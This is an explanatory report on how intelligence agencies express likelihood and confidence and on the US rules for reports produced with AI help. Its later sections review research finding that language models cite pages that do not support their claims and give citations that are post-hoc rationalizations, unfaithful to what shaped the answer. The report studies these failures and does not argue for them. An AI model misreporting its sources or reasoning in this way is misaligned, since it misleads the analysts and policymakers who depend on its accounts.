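*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that after the Iraq failure, virtually all intelligence organisations chose standardised words instead of numbers to express uncertainty. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the official British explanation that numbers would make judgments look too precise, because most of them do not rest on quantitative data.

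This objection is reasonable against "63%" but weak against "55–80%", which is no more precise than the official meaning of "likely". A Canadian intelligence unit tried using numbers from 2004 to 2011, in phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that its members resisted at first for much the same reason, but they got used to the numbers and gave more attention to their estimates.

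Probability words can also imply advice that the analyst didn't intend. In an experiment reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probability, while numbers did the reverse. This is a serious drawback for analysts who are supposed to stay out of policy. There was only mixed support in the same research for the idea that numbers make forecasters more credible.

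Mandel and Irwin advise caution about putting a numerical range in brackets after a probability word. In "it is likely (55–80%) that Norland will attack", the range defines "likely", but a reader may take it as the analyst's own estimate for this attack. The analyst may have 75–85% in mind, which spans two of the directive's bands. Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the words and giving the analyst's own range. They also describe a separate experiment with 1,202 people, using NATO's scale, in which ranges, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone.

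ICD 203 requires analysts to use the verbal terms, but it doesn't prohibit them from adding a numerical range and explaining whose range it is. A range would also make it easier to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration for AI systems is a separate question, covered in a later section.

### What does a confidence level mean?

The directive sets a scale for likelihood, but for confidence it only lists factors that may matter, without defining what makes confidence high, moderate or low. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024, with information up to April 2019, the lack of a definition made the directive hard to apply, but the main problem probably lies in the concept of confidence itself.

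The paper traces the idea of confidence to statistics. In the 1950s, analysts used the term to describe the margin of error around numbers such as Soviet production figures. They later applied it to judgments that had no numbers, without agreeing on what it meant in those cases. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in its sources, but soon gave up the scheme.

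Most agencies eventually adopted the same three confidence levels. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two agencies could therefore have the same evidence and report different levels. The paper adds that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

One objection to the concept is that the same factors determine likelihood and confidence. The paper calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then admit to low confidence. That seems right for an invasion, but an analyst can sometimes have good reason to give a strong estimate with low confidence. An analyst with little information about a country can still say that a coup there next week is very unlikely, because coups are rare everywhere. Stating low confidence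 would usefully warn the reader that a single report could change that estimate.

The paper offers four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. ODNI's later amendments to the directive did not change the passage on confidence.

Britain's PHIA has gone further, defining analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the foundations for an assessment of likelihood. Analysts rate it as high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence. This guidance largely answers the complaint about definitions, although customers may still misread the rating.

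Jackisch (2026), a researcher at the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, uses confidence differently in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*. The analyst starts with the base rate, meaning how often similar situations led to the outcome in question, and confidence determines how far the final estimate may depart from it. If one in ten similar build-ups ended in an invasion and the analyst's own reading of the evidence suggests 60%, low confidence would keep the final estimate nearer to 10%. The customer gets a single usable probability, but a reader who sees only that number can't tell whether it is low because the evidence is weak or because the risk is low.

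Others doubt that probability suits these questions. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, points out that if a man attended four of the last 17 parties he was invited to, that rate (24%) is little help in predicting whether he will accept a first invitation to a road trip. Levin, who owns a consultancy, proposes that analysts map their arguments and use the map to set their "analytic certainty". A map would show readers more of the reasoning, but to decide what to do, they would still need to know how probable the event is.

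The most useful part of a confidence statement for the reader is probably the reason given for it. Someone who doesn't know the difference between "moderate" and "low" confidence can still learn from "our only source heard it second-hand".

### Do analysts need seven bands?

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that the ICD 203 probability scale is too cumbersome to use. The analyst wrote or edited thousands of assessments, and a "tiny percentage" of them used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts mostly wrote "likely" or "unlikely", and in the former analyst's view, debates over whether to write "likely" or "very likely" added nothing for the customer. The essay proposes a scale with four probability bands.

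The essay describes one person's experience, but it is a useful warning that a mandatory scale may not be in regular use. However, its complaint that analysts have to judge probability in steps of five percentage points is mistaken, because five of the seven bands are at least ten points wide.

There is also evidence that people can make finer distinctions. Wintle and colleagues cite studies in which forecasters of similar events accurately distinguished nine to twelve numerical categories. But people asked to produce their own verbal terms usually come up with only five or six, so the limit may be more in their vocabulary than in their judgment.

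A different problem with the middle band is that analysts can use it to avoid committing to a judgment. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) found that "50–50" assessments from analyst training in the Dutch armed forces were less rigorous than the others and less useful to customers. "Roughly even chance" is sometimes the honest answer, but an analyst who gives it should explain whether the evidence is balanced or missing.

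## What do US intelligence rules require when AI helped to produce a report?

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and planned to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic software. The coworkers would sort incoming information, flag trends, draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

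Ellis promised that an AI coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that seems hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments. In the Norland example, writing "Norland is likely to attempt a landing" requires weighing the clerk's story against the chance that the ships are loading for an exercise. An analyst can reject the AI's draft, but only after reading its answer.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further than Defense One by describing the report as the work of AI alone. Neither outlet gave the report's subject or established whether it was an analytic product, which ICD 203 would cover, or a summary of raw information, which it would not. Someone at the CIA presumably chose the task and decided what to do with the result, so "without humans" probably refers only to the writing.

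Semafor also reported that Ellis expected AI coworkers in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. CIA Director John Ratcliffe seems unlikely to slow this rollout. He has said that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

ODNI issued the main rules for AI-assisted reports in two documents in the last weeks of the Biden administration. One covers how to cite an AI tool, and the other covers how agencies govern AI. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 has put part of the governance document in doubt.

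### How to cite an AI tool

An Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) fills in the details of a directive. ICS 206-01, which ODNI issued on 2 December 2024, explains how to apply ICD 206 to public and commercial sources. It replaced a 2017 version that, according to Pangea Research, did not mention AI. The 2017 version was not public, but the new one is unclassified. A former ODNI official told Federal News Network that companies and universities could therefore use it too.

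The standard covers publicly available information, such as a news article, and commercially available information, such as a satellite image sold by a company. It also covers open-source intelligence, which analysts derive only from those two. A trainer of open-source analysts told Federal News Network that the standard also applies to all-source analysis across the intelligence community, so it would apply to any commercial image used in a secret report on Norland's fleet.

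Pangea Research explains that analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to evaluate what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. The rule covers machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a guide with a checklist for analysts, lists the details to record:

- the name of the tool or system;
- performance figures, such as precision and recall;
- the origin of the training data;
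- the model's version and relevant parameters.

"Parameters" here must mean settings, such as the threshold at which the software reports a match, because a language model's billions of internal numbers would not fit in an endnote.

#### Classification models

A classification model sorts inputs into categories. Suppose such a model searches satellite images for Norland's landing ships. Its precision is the share of its detections that are landing ships, and its recall is the share of the landing ships that it detects. Raising the detection threshold usually produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so a reader needs to know the threshold as well as the precision and recall.

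Even correct figures can mislead. Suppose half the images in the model's test contained a landing ship, and the model flagged 90% of those images and 10% of the others. Its precision in the test was 90%. The analyst then runs it on 10,000 images of the whole coast, of which only 100 show a landing ship. The model flags 90 of those 100, but also 990 of the 9,900 images without one, so only 90 of its 1,080 detections, or about one in 12, are right. An endnote that gave the test precision of 90% would greatly overstate the model's precision in the search, so a useful citation has to describe the test as well.

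#### Generative AI

Citing a language model is harder because its output depends on the version, the wording of the prompt and any system-level instructions, which the developer or agency gives the model before the user types anything. Pangea Research gives the example of a model that summarises a set of reports differently when any of these changes. A language model also has no single accuracy rate to put in an endnote, since it may summarise news stories well and count ships badly.

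ICS 206-01 repeats ICD 206's rule on keeping records of sources that may change. A model's reply is such a source, because the same prompt may produce a different answer later, so saving only the prompt does not preserve the reply.

#### Data from third parties

Companies that sell data often get it from somewhere else. If the provider is not the original source, the citation should include who owns or created the data, where it is hosted, and any enrichments or changes.

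Suppose a commercial platform collects social media posts from dockworkers at Varn, estimates where each worker was standing and sells the result. An analyst who cites only the platform doesn't tell the reader that the posts came from one social network and that the locations are estimates. Under ICS 206-01, the reader should learn both. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) supports this by requiring agencies to make reasonable efforts to find the original source of commercial data and the method that produced it. Agencies must also assess the data's quality, including any biases where appropriate. If a vendor won't reveal its sources, Pangea Research advises analysts to disclose as much as they know.

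A language model with retrieval is much like that platform, since it collects other people's statements, alters them and presents the result as one answer. By the same reasoning, a citation to the model alone is incomplete when the model worked from documents the analyst could cite.

Because the standard focuses on public and commercial information, the rules for citing AI might not apply if a model inside the CIA summarised only secret cables. ICD 206 would still require the analyst to cite the cables. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's executive for open-source intelligence, called the standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

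### What ICD 505 requires

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, is the US intelligence community's general directive on AI. DNI Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. ODNI kept the directive under President Trump, with technical amendments to reflect his first executive orders, which ended federal diversity programs.

Much of ICD 505 is administrative. It creates chief AI officers, a model registry, and standards for documenting training data. The parts that matter most to a report's readers concern human responsibility, notice, traceability, and design.

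#### Human responsibility

Intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that come from using AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with and be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its findings when appropriate.

These rules do not require a person to write the report, and staff need only be *able* to review the AI's findings. The CIA's AI-generated report could therefore comply if an officer were accountable for it. That accountability gives officers a good reason to check the work, but readers still cannot tell whether anyone did.

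#### Notice to recipients

Agencies must tell recipients when intelligence community data was "produced or substantially influenced by IC AI", for example by adding a watermark. They can withhold the notice to protect operations, sources and methods, or security.

The directive does not define "substantially influenced". The phrase would surely cover a judgment drafted by an AI system but not a spelling correction. Translation is harder to classify. If the only report on the president's plans is in Norlandic, a model that renders "considered" as "approved" has changed the assessment, so translation of a crucial source ought to count. Search software can also have a large influence by ranking the documents an analyst sees, though few people would think to watermark a report for that reason.

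A watermark also gives readers very little information, because the same mark could go on a paper that an AI system wrote and on one for which it made a table. If the CIA does put AI coworkers into every analytic platform, most of its reports might carry the mark, and readers would soon stop noticing it. A sentence explaining what the AI did would be more useful, but ICD 505 does not require one.

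#### Traceability

Agencies must maintain traceability between an AI system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". For a model with retrieval, the software can record the prompt, the reply and the passages it copied into the prompt. If the model cites a harbour survey for a claim, a reviewer can then check that the survey was among those passages and contains the claim.

Such a log shows what the model received, but not which parts the model relied on. It also doesn't help with a claim that came from the training data. Later sections examine both problems. Under the words "maximum extent practicable", an agency could also buy a system that keeps poor records and argue that nothing better was available.

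Traceability can also allow more people to read a report. If an AI system could reveal classified data it has had access to, its outputs must by default carry the highest classification and tightest restrictions found in that data. Staff can apply a different marking where classification guidance justifies it, which should be easier if the agency can show which documents an answer came from.

#### Design for analytic standards

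When relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow analytic standards, including ICD 203 and ICD 206. This is the most important of these provisions for transparency because it makes the people who build and buy the tools partly responsible, and an analyst can't describe the sources of an answer if the software discards them.

The directive does not list the features such a tool would need, but McMahon (2024) had already tried to work some of them out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on security policy. It examines what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet ICD 203's third standard, on separating information from assumptions and judgments, and its fourth, on alternatives.

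Under the third standard, the tool would have to cite its source documents so that the analyst could check them and recreate the finding. It would also have to mark wording taken directly from a document and be able to present facts without interpreting them. McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who ran red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A summary that the suspect "drove evasively" turns those facts into a judgment. The tool should report the facts first, and then cite a source on counter-surveillance if it suggests that the driver was trying to escape surveillance.

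The tool would also have to keep its assumptions consistent and revise them when new evidence required it. If a second report established that somebody else was driving, the tool should withdraw its interpretation of the suspect's behaviour. To meet the fourth standard, it would have to offer a plausible alternative, state the assumptions behind it and explain why it was less persuasive.

Software can be built to include all these elements in a report. The next section covers the separate question of whether a model's explanation reflects how it actually reached its answer.

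#### Free public tools

ICD 505 exempts AI that is free to the public from everything except its risk management framework, if the agency uses the AI lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could therefore take a paragraph from a free chatbot and the directive's notice rule would not apply, although the reader has just as much reason to want to know about the AI. ICD 203 and ICD 206 would still apply, because their coverage depends on the type of report, not the tool.

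### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up the use of AI in national security. It "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance".

ICD 505 relies on NSM-25 in places. Agencies had to assess the impact of their AI systems in line with NSM-25, which also supplied the minimum practices and restrictions in the intelligence community's risk management framework.

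NSPM-11 does not name ICD 505 or any other intelligence community directive, and ICD 505 probably survives. Its stated authority comes from the National Security Act, a 2023 intelligence law and a standing executive order, and its provisions on responsibility, notice, traceability and design don't depend on NSM-25. Someone could argue that ICD 505 counts as "associated guidance" because it states that it advances the goals of NSM-25, but the phrase fits more naturally with the framework that the Biden White House published alongside NSM-25. A July 2026 copy of the list kept by the Federation of American Scientists still included ICD 505, with no note that ODNI had rescinded it.

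| Rule | Position after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| ICD 203 and ICD 206, on analysis and sourcing | Unchanged |
| ICS 206-01, on citing AI tools and third-party data | Unchanged |
| ICD 505 on responsibility, notice, traceability and design | Apparently still in force |
| ICD 505 on impact assessments and minimum risk practices | In doubt, because they refer to a rescinded memorandum |
| NSM-25 and its companion framework | Rescinded |

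ICD 505 may soon change. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, due by 3 September 2026. Once the guidance that the memorandum calls for is issued, the heads of intelligence agencies must align their own policies with it and then review them every year.

Under the memorandum, agency heads and commanders remain responsible for keeping AI use within the law, and agencies may not use AI to "embed ideological bias". The memorandum has no rule on telling readers that AI helped to produce a report.

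Two of its provisions could still make AI citations more reliable. One requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a vendor could replace a model without telling the agency, the version number in an endnote might be wrong and nobody could repeat the result. The other orders standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, which were due for review by early October 2026. If agencies tested their tools the same way, the performance figures that ICS 206-01 calls for would be easier to compare.

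Outside experts have mostly discussed other parts of the memorandum. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, sees it as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards, with testing inside government and accountability in the chain of command. He wants Congress to write the main elements into law. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, is more hostile in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

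Testing inside government is valuable, but it can't replace disclosure in the report. A model that gets 95% of its summaries right in a test may still get the one in a given report wrong, and the customer needs enough information to notice the error.

Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other technical tools. As ODNI described it then, the project was part of an effort to modernise computer systems and did not affect the rules for analysts' reports.

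### Is an AI system a source, a method or an author?

How much a report should disclose about an AI system depends partly on the system's role. The icebreaker in the Norland example is a good test case. The analyst had no information about its repairs and had to assume it would be ready in January.

Suppose the analyst now enters the question into a language model with retrieval. The software searches 400 port notices and news stories. The model's answer is that nine of the icebreaker's 12 earlier stays in dry dock ended within 14 weeks, so this one will probably end by mid-January. It then drafts a sentence for the report: "Norland's fleet is likely to be able to leave Varn by 31 January."

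| If the AI is | The main rule is | The report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| a source | ICD 206, with ICS 206-01 | The model's name, version, settings and prompt, with a descriptor of its known accuracy and weaknesses |
| a method | ICD 203's first standard | That software searched 400 documents and counted the dockings, how the analyst checked the count, and what the search may have missed |
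| an author | None that recognises an AI author | That the model drafted the judgment about the fleet, and which person or office reviewed it and takes responsibility |

#### As a source

According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 treats AI tools as sources. A tool's training data corresponds to a human source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures and biases to the source's limitations.

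This works well when a claim comes only from the model. If the model adds that Varn's shipyard works slowly in winter, and none of the 400 documents supports this, the analyst can honestly cite only the model. The descriptor would then have to warn that the claim's origin is unknown. Most analysts would sensibly look for a better source or leave the claim out.

The comparison with a human source is weaker for the dockings. An informant at the shipyard could have seen the icebreaker, but the model can only draw on other people's statements about it. ICD 206 calls for the most original usable source, here the port notices. Once the analyst has read and cited those notices, the model's output adds no evidence.

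Citing it next to the notices as further support could seriously mislead readers about how much evidence there is. A model that repeats a newspaper isn't a separate source, but readers can easily mistake it for one. In the Iraq estimate, the phrase "multiple sources" made the evidence for mobile weapons plants look much broader than it was.

#### As a method

McMahon suggests that the word "methodologies" in ICD 203's first standard is broad enough to include a statement of AI's role in a report. The search and the count both fit this reading. Such a statement also gives the reader information that endnotes can't, because endnotes cover only the documents the analyst used. Suppose the port publishes a notice when a ship leaves dry dock on schedule but often fails to publish one when repairs overrun. The model would have missed some of the long repairs, and "nine out of 12" would be too optimistic.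 A description of the search might reveal this problem, which 12 perfect citations would not.

McMahon also points out that software uses AI to process and organise so much information that analysts may not know when AI contributed to the findings they rely on, so a statement about AI use would be "uncertain at best". The third-party rule in ICS 206-01 partly addresses this problem for commercial data, because analysts should report any enrichments or changes that a provider made. Government databases pose the same problem but have no equivalent rule.

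ICD 206 has no format for describing a method, so analysts could claim to have met the standard whether they wrote "we used AI to review open sources" or gave the search terms, the number of documents and the results of a spot check.

#### As an author

Whoever writes an intelligence report has to defend its judgments to reviewers and customers, and takes the blame if the work was careless. A model can produce answers to a customer's questions, but it can't bear responsibility for the report. Under ICD 505, that responsibility stays with people.

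Still, a model that drafts a judgment does some of an author's work, which creates a problem under ICD 203's third standard. The sentence about the fleet depends on the assumption that the current repair is like the earlier ones. If those were routine maintenance, and the icebreaker is now in dry dock because it hit a pier, the average of past repairs is a poor guide. An analyst who had built the argument from scratch would probably have noticed the assumption, but one who only approved the sentence might not, and the report would then omit it.

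The drafting therefore matters to the reader even though a human is formally the author. A useful disclosure would include what the analyst did with the draft as well as the fact that AI wrote it, for example, "An AI system drafted this judgment, and we checked all 12 dockings but could not establish the reason for the current one".

Analysts can ask what the AI did for each important claim, since no single label fits the whole system. In this case, the port notices are the sources, the search is a method, and the analyst is the author of a judgment that the model drafted. The model is a source only where nothing better supports a claim. This approach is narrower than treating every AI tool as a source, but it would describe the evidence to readers more accurately.

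### Should ODNI change the rules?

McMahon wanted ODNI to amend ICD 203 by adding text under the standard of objectivity. Analysts who use generative AI to inform their judgments would have to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. They would also have to follow the community's ethics framework for AI and their agency's policies. McMahon limited the text to assessments and judgments so that analysts would not have to account for every piece of software that had sorted their data.

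The proposal came out in June 2024, seven months before ICD 505 made personnel responsible for analysis that draws on AI. ICD 505 weakens the case for the proposal but does not remove it. Analysts train in ICD 203 every year, so a rule there would be hard for them to overlook. The rule would also give reviewers a simple test, since analysts should remove any sentence they can't explain.

The requirement of independence is harder to apply. McMahon cites research in which some knowledge workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. Analysts who did this might sincerely believe they had thought for themselves, and they could explain the reasoning fluently because the model had supplied that too. As a safeguard, analysts could write down a provisional judgment and a likelihood before they see the AI's draft. A reviewer could then see how much the draft had changed their judgment. This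 would take extra time, so it makes most sense for major judgments.

The amendment would also do little for readers directly, because it would require analysts to be able to explain their work but not to disclose in the report that AI had contributed to it.

ODNI could go further and require analysts to mark every passage that came from AI and print the prompts, but it would be better to explain the AI's role in the text when a major judgment depends on it. The agency would then store the prompts, replies and search logs with its own copy for reviewers to inspect. Marking passages would be clear enough when a model had written one separate paragraph, but almost meaningless when an analyst had rewritten the model's draft three times, asked it for criticism and rewritten the draft again. The printed prompts could also take up more pages than the report.

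*AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't attend a foreign cabinet meeting or watch a missile site, so they delegate both the watching and the interpretation to an intelligence service. An analyst who passes the interpretation to an AI system delegates it a second time. The policymaker agreed to the first delegation but may not know about the second, which is a good argument for a notice that explains what the AI did.

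In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and readability, and can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. These pressures rarely cause an immediate error. If Edmondson is right, disclosure in individual reports won't be enough, because every report could be properly labelled while analysts slowly became worse at spotting a bad one.

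Two of McMahon's other proposals suit this problem better. One is a standing working group to study how AI affects analytic standards. The other is a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. For the pre-mortem, one committee would write scenarios in which analysts used an AI tool during a crisis, and a second would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. The effort both proposals require is small compared with the damage of a real failure, but ODNI may struggle to staff them after four rounds of layoffs.

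There is also pressure to work faster. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete unless it radically changes its processes, and proposes new investments and policy changes to prevent this. Even someone who puts transparency first should take the concern about speed seriously, because if it takes an hour to document a search that took a minute, analysts will be tempted to skip the documentation or hide the search.

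Small changes would probably be the most useful. ODNI could specify that "methodologies" in ICD 203 include any AI system that a major judgment depends on. It could also define "substantially influenced" in ICD 505, with examples such as translation and search. Instead of a bare watermark, it could require a sentence on what the AI did. These changes would not need an act of Congress, and NSPM-11 already requires the agencies to revise their AI policies.

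## Can an AI system report its own sources, confidence and reasoning accurately?

ICD 203 relies on analysts to describe their own evidence and reasoning. When an analyst writes that a judgment is based on one second-hand source, readers assume the analyst knows what the judgment is based on. That assumption is less safe with a language model, because the model generates both its answer and its explanation of that answer by predicting text.

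Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a short research proposal from a US Air Force unit, points out that a model can give different answers to identical questions and can invent its sources. It says a human analyst who behaved this way "would not be trusted at best".

Results from 2025 and 2026 are less bleak, but uneven. Simple software can now catch most invented sources, but models often cite real pages that don't support their claims. The best models give fairly reliable probabilities on test questions. Their explanations of how they reached an answer are less trustworthy than their citations or probabilities.

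### How does a citation get into an answer?

When retrieval software copies documents into the prompt, it gives each one an ID and adds instructions for using them. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how the presentation of documents affects which ones a model cites, includes a typical set of instructions. The model must answer only from the supplied documents and attach an ID to every factual sentence. It generates those IDs the same way it generates its other words, and the software can turn them into links.

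The ID is only the model's prediction of which document belongs beside the sentence. The process does not record which document the model drew on.

Suppose a model writes that Norland's icebreaker once spent 13 weeks in dry dock, and cites a port notice. A reader can ask whether the notice exists, whether it gives the 13-week figure, and whether the model took the figure from it. The model might instead have learned the figure in training and cited the notice as a plausible source.

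*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) names this distinction. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical term for retrieval.) A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a page that says so. The answer looks the same whether or not the model used the page.

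Some systems write the answer first and then look for matching documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard these citations as unfaithful by design.

### Do the cited sources exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten commercial systems. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of each system's addresses were invented. Some of these addresses may once have worked, because a real page that disappeared before it was archived would also count as invented.

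Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse than models that ran a single search, with a pooled rate of 10.7% against 4.8%. But OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5% and Google's had 13.3%, so system design probably matters more than report length.

Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks links and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, but most of a sample of those were live. A smaller model with the same program kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

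An agency whose model works from a closed library has an even easier fix, because its software can reject any ID that the search did not return.

### Do the sources support the claims?

A working link is only a minimal test of accurate sourcing. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

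The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. Some answers cited pages that did not contain the claims, and others gave no sources at all. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% across the other three assistants.

The Finnish broadcaster complained about "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer listed nine VRT pages but used only three. One of the other six was a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. ICD 206 bans human analysts from this sort of padding.

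These figures call for some caution because the journalists were judging how the assistants treated their own organisations' work, which may have made them strict, and the free versions were not the best models available. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems also fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one.

But paid models and research tools have similar trouble. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. The results for four of the models show the pattern.

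| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Citation errors show up only when someone compares a claim with the text of the cited source. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is well sourced.

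When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when combining too much material. This is a problem for agencies whose analysis has to draw on all available sources.

The method may exaggerate the failures. A language model judged whether each page supported the claim, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. If a citation came at the end of a passage, their software also applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so a page could fail for not supporting a claim it was not meant to support. Still, *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and research tools by researchers at Salesforce and Microsoft, found a similar range of citation accuracy, 40–80%.

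Results are better for simple questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main misinformation the charity was looking for. However, the chatbots were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources and sometimes presented outdated information as current. ICD 203 treats the age of information as a factor in its credibility, so outdated information would matter as much as inconsistent attribution in an intelligence report.

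### Did the answer depend on the source?

A retrieval log can't show which documents affected the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a method that Wallat and colleagues devised.

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence.
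3. They ask the question again and see whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

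The added words moved the citation for 9–15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. Without the added words, the same prompt would have produced the original citations. Wallat and colleagues had reported a figure of up to 57%, but for a different model and without this comparison.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None of them did better, and one did slightly worse. That makes sense, because an agent that gave the right answer but cited the wrong passage still earned the full reward.

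The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. All four models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and the leading commercial models may behave differently. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage is arguably following instructions, because the passage does contain some of the answer's words. A citation that stays in place also doesn't prove that the model used the passage.

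The faithfulness of a model's explanation matters little for a single fact that the analyst can check. If the port notice gives a figure of 13 weeks, the analyst can read and cite the notice, however the model arrived at the figure. Faithfulness matters more when a judgment draws on many documents and no single page contains it. If a model drafts the source summary statement, it may name the documents that look most important instead of those that shaped the judgment.

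### What makes a stated probability reliable?

AI researchers use "confidence" to mean the probability that an answer is correct, which is closer to what ICD 203 calls likelihood. A reader cannot tell from a figure of 60% for the icebreaker's return whether the model found 12 port notices or none, which is the kind of information a statement of confidence should include.

Calibration is the match between such figures and what happens. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to each of ten events, and seven happen. It gives a 20% chance to each of ten others, and two happen. The 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 90% forecasts are 20 points too high, so the average calibration error over all 20 forecasts is 10 points. If this pattern held over many more forecasts, a customer should read the model's "very likely" as "likely".

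A model can have no calibration error and still be useless for telling which events will happen. Nine of the 20 events happened, so a model that gave every event a 45% chance would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalises this failure to distinguish between events. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

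| Forecasts | Group in which 7 of 10 happened | Group in which 2 of 10 happened | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | 10 points | 0.205 |
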